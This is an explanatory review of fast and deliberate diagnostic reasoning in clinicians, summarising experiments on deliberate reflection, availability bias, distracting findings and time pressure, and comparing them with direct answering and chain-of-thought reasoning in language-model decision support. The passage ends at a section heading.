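# Fast and slow reasoning in clinical AI decision support: when deliberation helps diagnosis and when it misleads

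## How clinicians and language models reach a diagnosis

Diagnosis means working out which condition explains a patient's symptoms, examination findings and test results. Clinicians often do this within moments because they recognise a picture they have seen before. At other times they go slowly, setting out the evidence and weighing one possibility against another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now work in two ways that look similar. They can answer a clinical question at once, or first write out intermediate reasoning at length. Developers can build either behaviour into clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient. Doctors have long debated whether they would make fewer mistakes if they slowed down, and software designers now face the same question about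 their systems.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of adults in US outpatient care, some 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error each year. It also cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable around 795,000 people in the United States each year.

### One patient, diagnosed twice

Researchers usually study diagnosis with vignettes, which are written patient cases. Mamede and Schmidt (2023), in *Deliberate reflection and clinical reasoning*, describe a 48-year-old man who comes to the emergency department after a sudden attack of coughing, breathlessness and chest tightness that began as he climbed the stairs in his apartment. He had two similar attacks in the past month, one while cutting trees and one while repairing a sports court. Both passed within hours with rest alone, and he felt well between attacks.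 He smoked 30 cigarettes a day for about 20 years before stopping three years ago, and he has no history of allergy. The doctor hears wheezing in both lungs. The chest X-ray is clear, and the heart tracing (ECG) shows only non-specific changes. His blood oxygen is low during the attack, at 6.9 kPa, and recovers to 13.5 kPa once the symptoms pass.

A clinician reading a case may think "asthma" before reaching the test results, without going through a list. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) explains such recognition through illness scripts, which are mental scenarios of who gets a disease, how it unfolds and what signs it produces. A few of the patient's findings activate a script, which brings a hypothesis to mind. Doctors add traces of the patients they see to their scripts, which is partly why experienced doctors are fast.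 Radiology is the extreme case, where readers can detect abnormalities with roughly 70% accuracy after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds.

A second clinician also thinks of asthma, but then works through deliberate reflection, a structured procedure for re-examining a first diagnosis. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, give the steps in this order:

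1. Read the case and commit to an initial diagnosis.
2. Go back to the case and list the findings that support it.
3. List the findings that speak against it.
4. List the findings one would expect if it were true, but which are absent.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4 for it, then do the same for a further alternative.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and make a final choice.

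Mamede and Schmidt show the sheet a fourth-year medical student filled in for the breathless man. The student considered two alternatives to asthma: pulmonary embolism, a clot in a lung artery, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), lasting airway damage common in smokers.

| Diagnosis | Findings for | Findings against | Expected but absent | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Tightness, breathlessness, cough, wheeze, low oxygen; attacks follow exercise or allergens and then pass | Age at onset; no allergy; no family history of asthma | Use of accessory breathing muscles; prolonged breathing out | 1 |
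| Pulmonary embolism | Breathlessness, wheeze, tightness, ECG, smoking | Tightness instead of sharp pain on breathing; normal breathing rate; normal neck veins; clear X-ray | Fast breathing; coughing up blood; risk factors for leg clots | 2 |
| COPD | Attacks on exertion, middle age, long-term smoking, breathlessness, wheeze, low oxygen | Cough and breathlessness come only in episodes | Sputum; persistent cough; acidic blood from retained carbon dioxide; reduced breath sounds | 3 |

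The table shows some of the value of the exercise. Wheeze and breathlessness brought asthma to mind, but they support all three conditions, so they do little to distinguish between them. The man's age is a more useful clue because it counts against asthma and for COPD. The column of absent findings probably takes the most discipline to fill in, since nothing on the page prompts a reader to notice that a cough is missing.

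The table also has weak spots. Chest tightness appears both for and against embolism. Low blood oxygen supports asthma and COPD but is missing from the embolism row, although embolism commonly causes it. The student followed every step, and the ranking still rests on what a fourth-year student knows about clots. In the end asthma stays on top, exactly where the quick clinician put it. What the slow route added is a dangerous alternative in second place, with reasons attached. (Mamede and Schmidt give no confirmed diagnosis for the man, so the case illustrates the procedure without scoring a point for it.)

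Kuhn and colleagues describe the purpose as avoiding tunnel vision and the tendency to look only for confirming evidence. *Exploring the role of salient distracting clinical features* (Mamede, Splinter and colleagues, 2012) includes a case where that would matter. A patient with an overactive thyroid has main complaints that include muscle weakness in both limbs. The patient also takes pravastatin, a statin. Statins lower cholesterol but can damage muscle, so a doctor who notices the drug may settle on statin-related muscle disease and never consider the thyroid. Reviewing the case gives the doctor a chance to notice the less obvious findings, provided the doctor knows enough to interpret them.

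### Dual-process theory and the objection to it

Psychologists explain the difference between the two clinicians with dual-process theory, which holds that judgement draws on fast, automatic recognition (System 1) and on slow, effortful, conscious analysis (System 2). Evans and Stanovich, in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), propose that the fast processes supply a default response, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. Croskerry applied the theory to medicine in *Clinical cognition and diagnostic error* (2009) and argued that it explains how diagnosis fails. Many doctors have absorbed a blunter version of the theory. *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis*, for instance, describes System 2 as slower, verbal, deliberate and "less prone to error".

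*Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* explains that "system" refers to strategies and habits of thought, and not necessarily to separate parts of the brain. It also notes that System 1 sometimes produces highly accurate decisions from very little information. Fast reasoning is therefore not necessarily careless, and nobody in this debate wants emergency doctors to stop using pattern recognition.

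In *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024) defend a reading of dual-process theory in which intuition and analysis work together and draw on the same knowledge. They reject the reading in which intuition makes the errors, through mental shortcuts that go wrong (cognitive biases), and analysis corrects them. Everyone, including novices, starts with a quick hypothesis. Novices' hypotheses are vaguer and more often wrong, so they rely heavily on rules and algorithms. As they see more cases, their quick hypotheses improve, and they need less analysis and use it to confirm those hypotheses.

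Deliberate reflection fits this picture. Its first step is a quick diagnosis, and Mamede and Schmidt think that instructions to reflect help only once there is a tentative hypothesis to work on. The second clinician above therefore used both processes, and the first may well have done some checking without noticing. Rotgans (2015), in *It is time to progress beyond the System 1 versus System 2 dichotomy*, discusses a study in which Durning and colleagues analysed what participants said as they thought aloud about multiple-choice questions. Correct diagnoses came from combining the two systems, not from either alone. Rotgans also complains, with some justification, that researchers in both camps acknowledge the interaction "almost like a disclaimer" and that few of them study how it works.

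In *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024) argue that fast and slow reasoning are not independent processes, and that the kind of knowledge a doctor retrieves determines which one the doctor uses. Whether slowing down helps depends on why the diagnosis was wrong. It should help if the doctor had the knowledge but failed to check. If the doctor lacked the knowledge or could not retrieve it, more time will mostly lead to the same mistake.

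### Direct answers and written reasoning in language models

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes each token from the user's question and everything it has already written. In direct answering, the model starts its reply immediately after the question. If given the case of the breathless man, it might state a diagnosis in its first few tokens.

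In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to reason step by step before answering, and the model then computes its answer partly from that intermediate text. A user could paste in the steps of deliberate reflection and get back a table much like the student's. If the model instead names asthma first and gives reasons afterwards, those reasons played no part in producing the word "asthma", because the model had not yet written them.

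Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer without being told to, because their developers have trained them to do so. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, which followed the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of worked reasoning. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to answers that a checker could verify as correct. The text a model produces before its answer is called its reasoning trace. In a typical trace, the model defines the problem, breaks it into parts and then reconsiders its reasoning over several rounds before making a final decision. It often checks its work and backtracks, which is why traces read so much like a person thinking.

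Developers can also control how much a model reasons. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, describes a reasoning effort setting with possible values from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" up to "max", though the available values depend on the model. Its example uses GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models in December 2026. Lower effort gives faster replies and uses fewer tokens. The setting guides the length of the reasoning but does not fix it, since models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any given level. A thinking budget instead limits the number of tokens a model may use for reasoning.

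Whether a model reasons before answering can depend on a default setting that the developer never changed. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a programmers' reference page, records that GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, does no reasoning unless the developer asks for it. The models before it defaulted to medium effort and could not switch reasoning off. If a hospital's software supplier relied on the default, moving from one of those models to GPT-5.1 would have turned reasoning off.

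Some products show users the reasoning trace, and others show a summary of it. In documentation from the period of its o4-mini model (2025), OpenAI told developers that it did not expose the raw reasoning but that they could request a summary. An explanation is text written to justify an answer to the reader, such as a paragraph on why asthma fits the breathless man better than COPD does, and a model can write one without having produced a trace. Traces, summaries and explanations can all be fluent and medically sensible without being faithful, which means reflecting what actually determined the answer.

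### Where the comparison with human reflection stops

A longer reasoning trace certainly gives a language model more computation, because each token requires another pass through the network and becomes input for the next. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that reasoning models process each token no more deeply than the base models they were built from, and that their gains come from the longer text they have to work with. It is less certain that direct answering corresponds to System 1 and a reasoning trace to System 2, though the analogy is convenient and has some basis. Pelaccia and colleagues liken human memory to generative AI because both retrieve knowledge by similarity of associations.

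That extra computation may not do for a model what reflection does for a doctor. Kang and colleagues (2025), whose work Hu and colleagues summarise, found that when reasoning models go back over an answer, they usually confirm it. Including such second looks in the training data did help, but by making the model's first attempt more accurate. Other researchers in the survey disagree and credit reflection with keeping the reasoning from collapsing. Palod and colleagues (2025) found that the length of a reasoning trace often depends on how close the problem is to the training data, rather than on how much work the problem inherently requires. If a model wrote three pages about the breathless man, that would not show that his case was hard or that the model had considered embolism carefully. Newer models may behave differently, but these studies are reason enough not to apply results about doctors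 to models, or the reverse, without testing.

### Three decisions and three views

Anyone who builds or buys a diagnostic product based on a language model has to choose its reasoning mode, meaning whether it answers directly or reasons first, and for how long. In an emergency department, delay is itself a drawback. They also have to decide whether to show the clinician only a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings) or to include an explanation, a summary or the full reasoning trace as well. More text gives a doctor more to check, but it may also encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

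Sánchez argues that validation should test the clinician and the software together, because a model can score well on its own without making the doctors who consult it any better at diagnosis. Vignettes are also a limited test because, as Mamede and Schmidt note of the research on reflection, they supply all the information needed for the diagnosis, whereas a doctor in practice has to collect it.

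There are three main views on when deliberation improves a diagnosis. On the reflection view, a structured second look catches errors that a first impression misses, so more deliberation generally means better diagnosis. On the knowledge view, errors occur mainly because the diagnostician lacks the relevant knowledge or fails to retrieve it, and deliberation cannot make up for this. On the task-fitting view, deliberation helps when a problem is hard for the person or model but still within their knowledge, and otherwise it wastes time or does harm.

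## The case for deliberate reflection

Doctors who know enough medicine to make the right diagnosis still get some wrong. Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, attributes many of these errors to cognitive biases. A doctor who treated pneumonia yesterday thinks of it more readily today (availability bias). With that diagnosis in mind, the doctor notices the findings that fit and discounts those that do not (confirmation bias), then accepts it before checking it properly (premature closure). Croskerry therefore wants doctors to learn to recognise when a first impression is likely to mislead them, and to stop and look again.

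Reviews of past errors give this account some support. Sílvia Mamede and colleagues, in their 2012 paper on distracting findings, cite a study of American hospitals that implicated flawed reasoning in 74% of diagnostic errors in internal medicine. But reviewers who already know the right diagnosis tend to find the missed clue obvious, so such figures probably overstate the support for this account. Mamede and Henk Schmidt, who study medical education in Rotterdam, tested it more directly by trying to cause such errors in experiments and then seeing whether reflection would correct them.

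Mamede and Schmidt also differ from Croskerry over the remedy. They report that teaching doctors to spot biases in their own thinking has done little to improve their diagnoses, and argue that going back over the findings of the particular case, one step at a time, does help. Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016) judged bias training (known as "cognitive forcing") more favorably in their review, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, listing both it and guided reflection as strategies that consistently improved reasoning.

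### Causing the error, then repairing it

In the best-known experiment, published in JAMA as *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) tested 18 first-year and 18 second-year internal medicine residents (doctors training as specialists). The residents first judged whether the diagnoses attached to six cases were right. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled cases from the first round but had a different diagnosis. Finally, they went back over those four using deliberate reflection.

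Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. They were also twice as likely to give the earlier diagnosis when they had recently seen it. After reflection, their score on the look-alikes rose to 2.03. They received no new information between the two attempts, so they presumably already had the knowledge but had not used it, which is the main argument for reflection. Health Imaging's report *JAMA: Reflective reasoning hones diagnostic accuracy* says the researchers expected doctors with years of practice to be even more vulnerable, because reliance on quick recognition grows with experience.

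The first-year residents' results complicate this explanation. They scored higher on the look-alikes (2.03) than on the other cases (1.42), perhaps because the earlier examples had helped them. Reflection still raised their score to 2.31, although they had shown no bias to correct. Some of the improvement in both groups may therefore have come from making a second attempt.

Reading about a disease can cause availability bias, just as seeing recent patients can. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, Schmidt, Mamede and colleagues (2014) had 38 residents read the Wikipedia entry on one of two infections, Legionnaires' disease or Q fever. Six hours later, in what looked like an unrelated study, the residents diagnosed a set of cases. They averaged 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on cases that resembled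 the other one. Mamede and Schmidt report that reflection restored accuracy to the unbiased level.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, tried to produce the bias in a larger group, applying the 2010 method to 117 residents at three hospitals in the Netherlands and the United States. Mamede and Schmidt were both on the team. Residents were not significantly more likely to give the misleading diagnosis after seeing it in the opening round. A single recent case evidently does not reliably mislead doctors, and when it does not, reflection has no availability bias to correct.

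### Distracting findings

A case can also contain a misleading detail, like the statin that draws attention away from an overactive thyroid. In the 2012 study, Mamede and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which 34 residents and 50 fourth-year students had diagnosed four cases quickly and four by reflection. To encourage speed in the quick condition, the researchers had told participants they would need time for a word puzzle after each case. Five experienced internists, who did not know which answers came from which condition, then sorted the wrong answers by whether a distracting finding could explain them.

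Residents diagnosed an average of 2.09 of 4 cases correctly with reflection and 1.71 without it, while their distractor errors fell from 0.85 to 0.47 per resident. Out of 136 diagnoses in each condition, reflection produced 13 more correct answers and 13 fewer distractor errors, and other kinds of wrong answer changed little. Reflection did not help students. The paper concludes that reflection helps doctors overcome a distraction only if they know which findings distinguish one disease from another.

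The internists picked out the distracting findings after the experiment, so this study could not show that those findings caused the errors. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* (Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) could. It gave 58 fourth-year students in the United Arab Emirates 12 vignettes, each of which had three versions: with no distracting finding, with one at the beginning, or with one at the end. In one vignette, a 45-year-old lawyer has pain in the upper abdomen. An irregular liver, spider-like blood vessels on the chest and abnormal liver tests all point to cirrhosis. The lawyer also had prostate cancer surgery five years ago, and a student who fixes on that may answer "recurrent prostate cancer".

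Students averaged 0.27 out of 1 without a distraction, 0.11 when it came at the beginning and 0.17 when it came at the end. An early distraction also made them read about 11% faster per word. The paper presents this as the first direct measurement of premature closure, in which students settled on an answer and skimmed the rest. It acknowledges that students may instead have kept looking, but only for confirmation.

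Skimming cannot be the whole explanation. Students made almost as many distractor errors when the misleading finding came last (0.30 per case, against 0.33), and in that version they did not read significantly faster. The instructions also told students to hurry and stated that first impressions are often correct, which may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment had no reflection condition, so it strengthens the account of the error but does not test whether reflection reduces it. Al Essa and colleagues stress lack of knowledge as the reason people are susceptible to bias.

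### How reflection could repair an error

According to Mamede and Schmidt, reflection helps doctors retrieve knowledge they already have. When doctors list the evidence against their first diagnosis, they return to less conspicuous findings. These findings activate other illness scripts and suggest other diseases, and each new possibility gives doctors a reason to reinterpret the same findings.

Mamede and Schmidt call this explanation tentative, but some evidence fits it. They describe work by Ribeiro in which students who had reflected on cases of jaundice later recalled more accurate facts about the diseases that cause it than students who had only listed possible diagnoses. *Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment on heart examinations in which doctors used a checklist to review their first diagnosis. The review helped only when they could go back to the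 findings.

In a large experiment that went against the theory, Ilgen and colleagues asked almost 400 practising clinicians to diagnose vignettes. Those in the reflective condition listed the three most likely diagnoses, then wrote down which features supported each one and which it left unexplained. They did no better than the others. Mamede and Schmidt replied that doctors should think of alternatives one at a time, as they find evidence that does not fit, and that a list drawn up in advance leaves little room for surprises. They may be right, but their reply considerably narrows the claim that reflection improves diagnosis. The two procedures also look very similar on paper, so a hospital that meant to adopt one could easily end up with the other.

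Some of the most impressive results come from using reflection as a way of studying. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) had 91 Brazilian residents compare look-alike diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. A week later, the researchers exposed them to a misleading case. Residents who had not practised on the relevant diseases were twice as likely to be misled by it, and their accuracy was 40% lower. Mamede and Schmidt describe a similarly delayed benefit among fourth-year students. Those who practised with deliberate reflection did worse than their classmates on an immediate test but better a week later. In both experiments, the reflection ended long before the test that showed its benefit, so the participants must have learned something that lasted, which fits the knowledge view.

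### Reflection or simply more time

A doctor who reflects also spends longer on the case and gets a second attempt at it. The 2010 experiment cannot separate the effect of reflection from the effects of extra time and a second attempt, because no resident made a second attempt without the reflection procedure. In the distractor study, everyone had eight minutes per case, but residents in the quick condition spent part of that time on the puzzle, and the researchers did not record how much.

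In the *Think Twice* trial, run in Bern in 2018, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues recruited 167 doctors with about five years of practice who had just sat their specialist examination in internal medicine. The doctors diagnosed eight difficult cases as quickly as they could without sacrificing accuracy, then saw each case again. The researchers randomly assigned each doctor one of four instructions for this second look. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with half marks for partly correct answers.

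| Instruction for the second look | First score | Final score | Average time on second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a final diagnosis, with no other task | 0.21 | 0.23 | 79 seconds |
| List findings that support the first diagnosis | 0.24 | 0.31 | 108 seconds |
| List findings that contradict it | 0.22 | 0.26 | 117 seconds |
| List both kinds of finding | 0.19 | 0.25 | 129 seconds |

Overall the average rose from 0.22 to 0.26, or about four more correct diagnoses per 100 cases. The four groups did not differ significantly, and the researchers concluded that simply returning to the case was enough. The null result is weak support for that conclusion, because they had planned the trial to detect medium-sized effects and could easily have missed a small advantage for the structured tasks. Doctors with no extra task gained only 0.02, while the other groups gained between 0.04 and 0.07.

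Doctors who looked only for supporting evidence improved at least as much as those who looked for contradictions. This is also odd if, as the reflection view holds, much of the benefit comes from looking for evidence against a favourite diagnosis.

No group in Bern had to name alternative diagnoses and examine each in turn, so none carried out the full reflection procedure. The authors note that in earlier studies full reflection took five to seven minutes per case and improved accuracy on complex cases by 40% or more in relative terms, compared with roughly 20% in Bern. They consider the full procedure too slow for ordinary practice. A two-minute second look is more realistic but helps less.

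Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, controlled for elapsed time in another way. They showed 61 final-year students in Brazil 12 photographs of skin lesions and gave them 30 seconds to make each first diagnosis. For the next three and a half minutes, one group reflected on the lesion while the other looked for medical terms in a crossword. Everyone then gave a final diagnosis.

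The reflecting students ended with 49.7% correct and the crossword group with 38.4%. About half of this gap existed at the start (46.0% against 40.5%). The researchers had allocated whole classes, not individual students, to each condition. The change within each group is therefore a fairer measure. The reflecting students gained 3.8 percentage points and the crossword group lost 2.1, so a pause does not help by itself. But the crossword kept students from thinking about the lesion, and unguided thought for the same three and a half minutes might have worked as well as the procedure.

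In the 2021 experiment *Learning to diagnose accurately through virtual patients*, participants' diagnostic scores rose from 0.50 to 0.57 while they paused to reflect on a simulated patient, and they finished at 0.58. Participants who worked through the same patients without a reflection phase finished at 0.55, so a study without this comparison group could easily have overstated the benefit of reflection.

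A decisive trial would give two groups equal time with the case in front of them and give only one group the procedure, but none of these experiments did that. Two further studies cannot settle the matter either, because they are correlational. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) covers 12,400 simulated cases completed by 1,066 North American medical students. Scores for justifying the diagnosis were 50% higher in the cases that students got right, but a student who knows the disease will justify it better anyway. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) found that people with a reflective disposition held fewer misconceptions about what a positive test result means, as did people with more clinical expertise.

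### How large the benefit is

In *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019) reviewed 44 studies, with 4,380 participants, of workshops, checklists, feedback and several other ways of improving diagnosis. Because of methodological problems, they could pool results only for reflection. They calculated an effect size of 0.38 for guided reflection (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.52).

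An effect size of this kind is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.38 means that the average clinician who reflects scores higher than about 65% of those who do not. A randomly chosen clinician who reflected would outscore a randomly chosen one who did not about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

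Students' scores in the dermatology experiment had a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. On that scale, an effect of 0.38 would amount to roughly five more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, with a confidence interval of about three to seven. This improvement is modest for an individual doctor but clearly worthwhile for a health system that could get it cheaply on difficult cases.

A later estimate, from *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and colleagues, 2022), is lower. The paper pooled 29 experiments on tools that clinicians could use on the job. Results varied widely, with an estimated 70% of the variation due to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. Excluding three studies that had trained participants with the tool before measuring its effect reduced that share to 38% and gave a pooled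 effect of 0.20 (interval 0.10 to 0.29). On the dermatology scale, this is a little under three extra correct diagnoses per 100.

The two estimates do not clearly conflict, because their intervals overlap slightly and they measure different things. Prakash and colleagues isolated guided reflection, and recommend that doctors practise it mainly during their education. Staal and colleagues combined many kinds of reasoning tool and excluded studies with prior training. They found no factor associated with larger improvements, so their analysis gives no reason to expect reflection to outperform other tools at work. For a hospital that wants to give busy doctors a form or a prompt, 0.20 is probably the better guide.

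### Ordinary patients

Both figures may still be too high for everyday practice, because the experiments on reflection rely heavily on cases in which first impressions fail. The Bern researchers chose cases that earlier participants had usually got wrong. In the 2010 study, the residents reflected only on the look-alikes, so nobody knows how many correct diagnoses they would have abandoned after reflecting on the other cases. When Mamede and Schmidt compared complex with straightforward cases, reflection helped residents on the complex ones and made no difference on the others. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (2018) used cases that were hard but not designed to mislead, and gives this as one possible reason for its null result.

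Suppose, for illustration, that one patient in ten has a case difficult in a way that reflection helps with, and that reflection yields five extra correct diagnoses per 100 such patients. A doctor who reflected on every patient would then gain one correct diagnosis per 200 patients, while spending several extra minutes on each patient. Steven Pauker and John Wong raised a related objection in the editorial that accompanied the 2010 paper. AuntMinnieEurope's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes their view that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical", and that nobody had shown how to tell when a useful mental shortcut was becoming a harmful bias.

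Doctors could select cases for reflection by how confident they feel, if they are well calibrated, meaning their confidence matches how often they are right. The students in the dermatology study were poorly calibrated. On the six harder lesions, those who had reflected were right 23% of the time but rated their confidence at 59%. Reflection had no significant effect on calibration overall. Costa Filho and colleagues suggest that judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it, so people would be least able to notice their errors in the areas where they make the most errors. Mamede and Schmidt are more hopeful, and cite studies in which physicians had some sense of whether their solutions were correct.

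Medical educators are teaching deliberate reflection. I.M. Matters' *Optimizing clinical reasoning during the diagnostic process* (2025) reports on a session at the American College of Physicians' annual meeting where speakers told doctors to ask what fits, what doesn't fit and what is missing, which are the three columns of the reflection table. It is unclear how well doctors and students retain such lessons. In *Teaching medical students to apply deliberate reflection* (2024), students who had learned the procedure later remembered more of the findings relevant to their diagnosis in three new cases, but not in three harder ones. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier tried teaching it to residents and found no increase in reflective reasoning on later cases.

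A little evidence comes from real patients. *A Novel Tool for Diagnostic Reflection and Calibration*, a conference abstract, describes residents who used a reflection form on their own cases. The diagnosis later changed substantially in 6.5% of high-confidence cases and did not change in 35% of low-confidence cases. The residents' confidence was therefore informative but far from perfect. If they had reconsidered only the cases they were unsure about, they would have skipped some in which the diagnosis later changed and spent time on many in which it did not.

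## The case that knowledge matters more than reflection

A doctor who reflects on a case without looking anything up has only their own knowledge to work with. Geoffrey Norman, Jonathan Sherbino and Sandra Monteiro, researchers at McMaster University, argue that most diagnostic errors happen because the doctor does not know the disease well enough or has not seen enough patients with it. Pelaccia and colleagues, a team that includes Norman and Sherbino, compare fast and slow thinking to engines and knowledge to the fuel for both, and they attribute most errors to problems with knowledge. In their view, this knowledge comes mainly from past patients rather than textbooks, and a senior doctor reasons no better than a medical student but has seen thousands more cases.

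They also doubt that anyone can reliably tell when a bias has caused an error. In an experiment they describe, Zwaan and colleagues asked members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis to look for biases in written case scenarios. The members agreed on which biases were present no more often than chance would predict, and they found twice as many when the scenario's last sentence revealed that the diagnosis was wrong. If specialists cannot reliably identify biases in written cases, a busy doctor is unlikely to notice their own.

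If hasty first impressions cause most diagnostic errors, quick diagnoses should be wrong more often than slow ones, and doctors should improve when made to slow down. If missing knowledge causes most errors, quick diagnoses should be at least as accurate as slow ones, because a doctor who knows the disease recognises it at once. Extra time should then make little difference.

### Quick diagnoses are more often right

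In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just sat a national licensing examination. Longer response times went with lower accuracy (correlation −0.54). Faster answers were more often right in 23 of the 25 cases, and the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for examination scores. In 19 of the cases, graduates with more experience of the diagnosis did better.

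This is good evidence that speed itself does not cause most errors, but much weaker evidence that slowness causes any. A doctor who recognises a disease answers quickly, while a doctor who doesn't recognise it keeps reading, runs out of ideas and eventually guesses. The long time is then a result of difficulty, and the slow doctor might have done even worse if forced to hurry. Analysing each case separately removes part of this problem, since every doctor faces the same patient, and adjusting for examination scores accounts for general ability. But neither method accounts for whether a particular graduate knew the particular disease. The correlation therefore fits the knowledge view well, but it doesn't show what effect the extra thinking had.

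Another weakness, which Staal and colleagues noticed, is that the faster participants might simply have been better doctors. But when they compared each resident's correct and incorrect diagnoses, the correct ones were still faster, at 115 seconds against 129. The residents also rated the cases they got right as less complex, so difficulty may explain some of the difference, as Staal and colleagues acknowledge.

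Other studies show that difficulty and knowledge directly affect speed. In *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, residents received cases with a suggested diagnosis that was either right or wrong. They spent longer on cases with a wrong suggestion, but their time did not differ significantly between cases they diagnosed correctly and cases they got wrong. In *Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns*, expert gastroenterologists diagnosed 77% of cases correctly in an average of 5.5 seconds, while second-year medical students diagnosed 62% correctly in 8.2 seconds. Knowledge made the experts both faster and more accurate, and that alone can produce a link between speed and accuracy even if deliberation has no effect.

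One detail in the study by Staal and colleagues favours the reflection view. A few residents gave the misleading diagnosis that the researchers had planted, and those errors took 115 seconds on average, the same as correct answers, whereas other errors took 136 seconds. The first figure comes from only 28 residents and the difference was not statistically significant, so this is no more than a hint. If it holds up, some errors are quick, and they are the kind that the reflection view predicts.

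### Asking doctors to slow down

To learn how time affects diagnosis, researchers have to vary it experimentally. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) gave 20 internal medicine cases to second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools. They told the 96 residents who took part in 2010 to be as quick as possible without making mistakes, and the 108 who took part in 2011 to be careful, thorough and reflective. The second group spent longer on each case (89 seconds versus 69), but its accuracy was about the same (45.0% versus 44.5%).

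The comparison was not randomised, because the groups came from different years, but nothing suggests that one year's residents were much stronger. With about 100 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 0.27 standard deviations either way. The result is hard to reconcile with an effect as large as 0.38, Prakash and colleagues' pooled estimate for guided reflection, but the study could have missed an effect of 0.20, the later estimate for reasoning tools in general.

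In both groups, incorrect diagnoses took an average of 17 seconds longer than correct ones, the same pattern Sherbino and colleagues had found. The groups differed in pace by 20 seconds, but this made no detectable difference to accuracy. The natural reading is that hard cases slowed the residents down, and that slowing down neither helped nor harmed their accuracy. A smaller study of trainee oral and maxillofacial surgeons, *Diagnostic Errors*, found similar results. Trainees with 30 minutes for the whole set took 68 seconds per case, those with 15 minutes took 52, and their error scores did not differ significantly.

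Extra time can help a great deal when people use it to gain new knowledge. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions from memory and then again with a system for searching the medical literature. Accuracy rose from 36% to 65% among those under low time pressure, but only from 31% to 41% among those under high time pressure. Participants had scored barely better than guessing from memory, so they had little knowledge to reflect on and needed time to look things up.

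Pelaccia and colleagues prefer to build knowledge beforehand, by having trainees work through many cases that share a symptom but have different causes. They cite an experiment in which students who learned to read electrocardiograms from such mixed examples were about 50% more accurate on a new test.

### A voluntary second look

An instruction given at the start may come too early to help, since the doctor has no diagnosis to doubt yet. *Reflecting on Diagnostic Errors* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2015) tested an instruction given afterwards. Forty-seven residents diagnosed 16 written cases under time pressure, then read a message asking them to reconsider every diagnosis carefully and either keep or change it.

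The residents changed 60 of 745 diagnoses. Sixteen went from wrong or partly right to correct, and three went the other way, which raised the number of correct diagnoses from 309 to 322. The average score rose from 1.20 to 1.22 out of 2. The diagnoses they changed had initially averaged only 0.64, against 1.25 for the ones they left alone, so the residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong. But 420 of the 436 diagnoses that were not fully correct at first were still not fully correct at the end.

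Monteiro and colleagues think that residents who knew the disease diagnosed it correctly the first time, and that the others lacked the knowledge to correct their answers however long they looked. That may be true, but the experiment cannot distinguish residents who could not find their errors from residents who barely looked for them. Residents spent an average of 97 seconds reading each case the first time and 17 seconds the second time, which is long enough to confirm an answer but probably too short to find a reason to doubt it.

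Another result fits poorly with the knowledge view. Third-year residents should know more than first-years, but their first-pass scores were not significantly higher (1.27 against 1.17), and second-years scored higher than both at 1.35. With 47 residents, the study could easily have missed a real effect of training, but its results do not directly support the paper's advice to work on knowledge instead.

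### When students abandon the right answer

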